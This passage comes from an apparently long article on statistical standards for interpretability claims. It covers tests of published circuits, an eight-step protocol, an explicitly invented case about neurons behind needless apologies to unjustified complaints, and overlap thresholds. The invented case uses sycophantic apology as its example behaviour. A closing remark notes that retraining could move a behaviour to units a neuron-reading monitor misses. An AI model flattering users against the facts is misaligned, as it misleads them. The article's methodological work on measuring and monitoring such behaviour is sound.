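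The minimality test needs examples of useless connections. Shi and colleagues obtained them by adding a random path to the circuit, which they assumed contributed nothing, and removing one of that path's connections. They applied a Bonferroni correction because the test covers every connection in the circuit.

The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from networks that researchers had built to carry out a known algorithm, so the correct circuit was known.

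| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (built by hand) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Calculating the proportion of x's (built by hand) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text, two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Names, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Years, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Naming arguments in code documentation, four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

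(The caption of the paper's results table says that a tick means the null was rejected, but the text treats retaining the null as a pass. The last entry is unclear because the table shows a pass, while an appendix reports that fewer than half of this circuit's connections differed significantly from useless ones.)

#### Why passing can be too easy

A small dataset makes the equivalence test easier to pass, because the test has less power to reject the null hypothesis. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on only 20% of prompts. With 100 prompts, the test easily rejects equivalence. With ten prompts, the circuit outscores the model on two, the p-value is 0.18, and the circuit passes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real differences.

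To demonstrate equivalence, statisticians usually reverse the hypotheses, so that the null hypothesis is that the two things being compared differ by more than the tolerance. A circuit that won on exactly half the prompts would then need about 75 prompts to pass, and a small study would be inconclusive.

Failing a test can also be less serious than it seems. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the full model, not by how much, so a circuit that scored very slightly lower on every prompt would fail. The independence test could reject a good circuit if some prompts are easier for both the full model and the damaged one.

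Passing the independence test is also some evidence that a circuit is unique. If a separate set of units could take over when the circuit is removed, the remaining model would still perform the task, and the circuit would probably fail the test. But passing doesn't rule out alternatives that overlap with the circuit, like the ones with a shared core that Makou and colleagues found.

#### Comparison with random circuits

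Shi and colleagues also propose less strict tests that compare a circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, a circuit has to beat significantly more than 90% of them, which means at least 96.

The names and years circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This is not very surprising, because a random circuit that omits a tenth of the connections usually lacks some that the task needs. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model.

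When the replacement values came from altered prompts, removing the names or years circuit did more damage than replacing all of the model's activations, but this did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit's quality cannot be judged solely by the damage from removing it.

In the minimality tests, the researchers could remove about 50% of the connections in the years circuit and 20% of those in the names circuit without making either much worse at reproducing the model's behaviour. A localization percentage based on the published years circuit would therefore be about twice as high as necessary.

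### A protocol in order

The order of the steps matters because each choice can bias the ones that follow. Researchers have used most of these steps separately, but the three-way split and the complete sequence are new proposals.

1. **Fix the claim and the analysis.** Before looking at results, write down the behaviour, the type of claim, the units, the pool, the intervention and the cutoff rule. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) explains that choosing a test after seeing the data can invalidate its p-value even if researchers run only that test.
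2. **Split the prompts into three parts.** Use the first to rank units, the second to choose the cutoff and the third to measure the effect. Keep prompts from the same template or source text together.
3. **Rank the units.** If the paper will make claims about individual units, control the false discovery rate. A claim about the set as a whole doesn't require every member to pass.
4. **Draw the recovery curve and apply the cutoff rule.** Report the counts for several targets, such as 50%, 90% and 99% of the effect.
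5. **Test the selected set once on the third part.** Compare it with matched random sets, and check for damage to unrelated abilities.
6. **Repeat the selection.** Redraw the prompts and change the analysis seed, repeating steps 3 and 4 each time. Claims about a type of model also require retrained copies.
7. **Vary the defensible choices.** Repeat the analysis with other reasonable rankings, replacement values and prompt formats.
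8. **Report the range.** Give the main result, its interval and the results of the alternative analyses.

Step 7 is a multiverse analysis like Mahale's. *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on visualising such analyses, describes a related method, extreme bounds analysis, which looks for the smallest and largest estimates. Those two numbers can be misleading without the choices that produced them. If zero ablation gives 3% and resampling gives 0.1%, the two methods may be testing different claims, in which case a paper making the claim should report the two results separately.

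A list of choices will rarely cover everything that affects a result. *ForkSCOPE* cites a 2022 study in which many research teams analysed the same question, and the choices the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation between the teams' results. An independent team that repeats a study from its written claim can therefore reveal differences that the original researchers' list would miss.

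### An invented case: from 0.5% to a supported statement

Suppose a paper reports that "0.5% of neurons control needless apologies" in a model with 400,000 feed-forward neurons. The paper, the model and all the numbers in this example are invented.

The model apologises 60% of the time when a user complains about a correct answer and 10% of the time when there is no complaint, so the complaint adds 50 percentage points. The researchers ranked neurons on 600 prompts and set the top 2,000 to zero. On the same prompts, the apology rate fell from 60% to 12%. Setting random neurons to zero instead, in five separate sets, lowered the rate by an average of 2 points.

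A second team follows the protocol with 3,000 new prompts, using 1,500 to rank the neurons, 500 to set the cutoff and 1,000 for the final test. It decides in advance to replace each selected neuron's activation with its activation on the same question without the complaint. The cutoff is the smallest number of top-ranked neurons whose replacement removes half of the 50-point effect.

| Check | Invented result | What follows |
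|---|---|---|
| Recovery curve | Half the effect takes 1,200 neurons, and 90% takes 10,800 | The share is 0.3% or 2.7%, depending on the target |
| Test on new prompts | The apology rate falls by 24 points (95% interval: 21 to 27) | The 1,200 neurons account for about half the effect |
| 199 matched random sets | The average fall is 4 points and the largest is 9 | The neurons influence the behaviour (p = 0.005) |
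| Tests of single neurons | 140 of the 1,200 pass at a false discovery rate of 5% | The claim concerns the set, not each neuron |
| 100 bootstrap samples | Half the effect takes 800 to 1,800 neurons, and the average Jaccard index is 0.52 | The share is fairly stable, but the list of neurons is not |
| 16 defensible analyses | Half the effect takes 600 to 3,200 neurons | The share ranges from 0.15% to 0.8% |
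| Patching the set into runs without a complaint | 30% of the effect appears | The set is not sufficient |
| Search that excludes the set | 2,000 other neurons also remove half the effect | The set is not unique |

The evidence supports this statement:

> Replacing the activations of 1,200 of 400,000 feed-forward neurons (0.3%) removed 48% of the additional apologies that followed an unjustified complaint (95% interval: 42% to 54%). Replacing those of matched random neurons removed 8%. Across 16 analyses, removing half the effect required replacing the activations of between 0.15% and 0.8% of neurons. Removing 90% required replacing 2.7% in the main analysis. Replacing the activations of a separate set of 2,000 neurons also removed half the effect.

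The original figure of 0.5% lies inside the reported range, but the evidence does not support the word "control". About half the effect remains when the selected neurons are neutralised, and other neurons can be used to achieve the same reduction.

The new test also found a smaller effect, 24 points compared with 48. Part of the difference is due to the smaller set of neurons, since the recovery curve implies that 2,000 neurons would remove about 31 points. The remaining 17 points could come from testing on the prompts used for selection, from zero ablation, or from differences between the two sets of prompts.

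### What justifies an overlap of 0.7 or 0.8?

Several papers propose minimum levels of agreement between repeated analyses.

| Proposal | What has to agree | Minimum | Repetitions | Result in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavus and colleagues | Units selected from bootstrap samples | Average Jaccard index of 0.7 | At least 5 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Méloux and colleagues | Connections selected from bootstrap samples | Average Jaccard index above 0.8 | At least 100 | 0.56 on average |
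| Mahale | Written conclusions from different analyses | 80%, 90% or 95% of analyses | Every combination in the grid | 41.1% |

None of these minimums is based on a calculation of the harm a wrong answer would do, and the two for overlap are provisional guidelines. Mahale fixed the three levels before the main analysis, so the results could not influence them, but this does not explain why 80% is enough.

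#### The same overlap means different things

The practical difference between minimums of 0.7 and 0.8 depends on the size of the selected sets. Two sets of 100 units have an index of 0.80 if they differ in 11 members and 0.71 if they differ in 17. For sets of ten, one difference gives 0.82 and two give 0.67, so both minimums allow exactly one. For sets of four, one difference gives 0.60, so both minimums require identical sets. Cavus and colleagues' NQ-Open search selected only four neurons, so it was very unlikely to meet their standard.

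Very large sets have the opposite problem. Two random sets that each contain 90% of the pool have an expected index of 0.82, which passes both minimums. Researchers could correct for chance with

J′ = (J − J₀) / (1 − J₀)

where J is the observed index and J₀ is the index expected for random sets of the same size and layer composition. The corrected index is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical sets.

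Overlap matters only for some claims. If a paper names particular neurons for developers to monitor, the list must be stable. If it claims only that a certain share of neurons is involved, the count must be stable, but the neurons can differ. If it presents a method that finds a working set each time, the main test is whether a set found on one sample works on another. Makou and colleagues' circuits passed that test despite limited overlap.

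#### A required share of agreeing analyses

Mahale's criterion applies to the conclusion that readers will use, so analyses can find different circuits and still meet it if they support the same statement. But agreement depends on how detailed the statement is. When there were two possible statements, 72.9% of the analyses agreed on the most common one, compared with 41.1% when there were twelve. Researchers could therefore meet the criterion by making their conclusion vaguer.

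The loosest version also conflicts with another threshold in the same study. Mahale treated a flip rate above 20% as a sign of instability. If exactly 80% of analyses agree, two randomly chosen analyses will disagree at least 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A result needs at least 89% agreement to satisfy both criteria.

The share also depends on which analyses are in the grid. Adding five minor variants of one method gives that method more weight, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Weighting families of methods equally would reduce this problem, but researchers would still have to decide what counts as a family.

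A minimum overlap would be easier to defend if it were based on the decision the result is meant to support. If a monitor can tolerate a 5% loss in detection, researchers can measure how much detection falls when they use neurons selected from another sample, then set the minimum overlap that keeps the loss within 5%. Anani and colleagues' guarantees are also easier to interpret than an overlap score alone because each covers a stated number of changes to the dataset, though someone still has to decide how many changes are realistic.

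### Objections to strict standards

#### Cost

Many of the checks take little computing time. Huang's full analysis of GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on a laptop processor. The random sets needed no extra model runs because Huang reused the measured effects of single heads. Shi and colleagues report that their software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

Testing random sets takes more computation on larger models, but it is often still practical. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion operations per token. Testing 199 random sets on 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or just under half an hour on a processor that sustains 200 trillion operations per second.

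Repeating the selection can take even less compute. If a method averages scores over prompts, researchers can store each prompt's scores and resample those. For 458,752 neurons and 1,500 prompts, the scores take up less than 3 gigabytes at four bytes each. Researchers do need to refit classifiers for each sample.

The objection is much stronger when a study requires long generated answers, human grading or retraining. Few research groups can train several copies of a large model to test whether a localized mechanism recurs. The standards make strong claims harder to support, but researchers can still publish a weaker claim about the one model they studied.

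#### Useful interventions without a unique set

An intervention to reduce false answers can be useful if it works reliably on new prompts and does little damage, even if other neurons would work equally well. For this purpose, the standards therefore do not require a developer to show that the chosen neurons are unique. For a monitor, it is enough to show that the neurons predict the behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues agree that different uses need different degrees of precision. They say steering may need only the right group of internal directions, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual elements. But they object to judging interpretability only by success on test tasks, because when several internal explanations fit a test equally well, success on it doesn't show which interventions will still work under new conditions.

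That argument is strongest when researchers can't test the new conditions in advance. When they can, a direct test may be more useful than a theoretical guarantee whose assumptions might not hold. In either case, a successful intervention doesn't support the claim that a behaviour is located in 0.1% of the network, and a paper can report a useful intervention without making that claim.

If a monitor reads only one of several interchangeable sets of units, further training might shift the behaviour to a set the monitor doesn't read. Developers would therefore need to retest the monitor after each update, even if it worked perfectly on the original model.

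#### Weak but real units

Strict corrections for multiple tests hide weak effects. In the invented example, only 140 neurons passed the corrected test individually, but the set of 1,200 had a clear effect.

Researchers can estimate how many units have an effect without identifying each one. Units with no effect have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half should be above 0.5. Suppose 196,000 of the 400,000 neurons have p-values above 0.5. Doubling that gives an estimate of 392,000 neurons with no effect, which leaves about 8,000 that probably have one. The estimate requires valid p-values, and correlations between neurons can make it imprecise. It also tends to miss effects so weak that their p-values are spread almost evenly.

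Measurements more sensitive than accuracy also help. On Huang's copying task, GPT-2 small was right 99.5% of the time, so a unit could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Log-probability can detect that drop in confidence.

A paper can report both the number of units that individually pass a strict test and an estimate of how many have any effect. The strict test is suited to choosing neurons for further study, and the estimate is a better guide to how widely the behaviour is spread.
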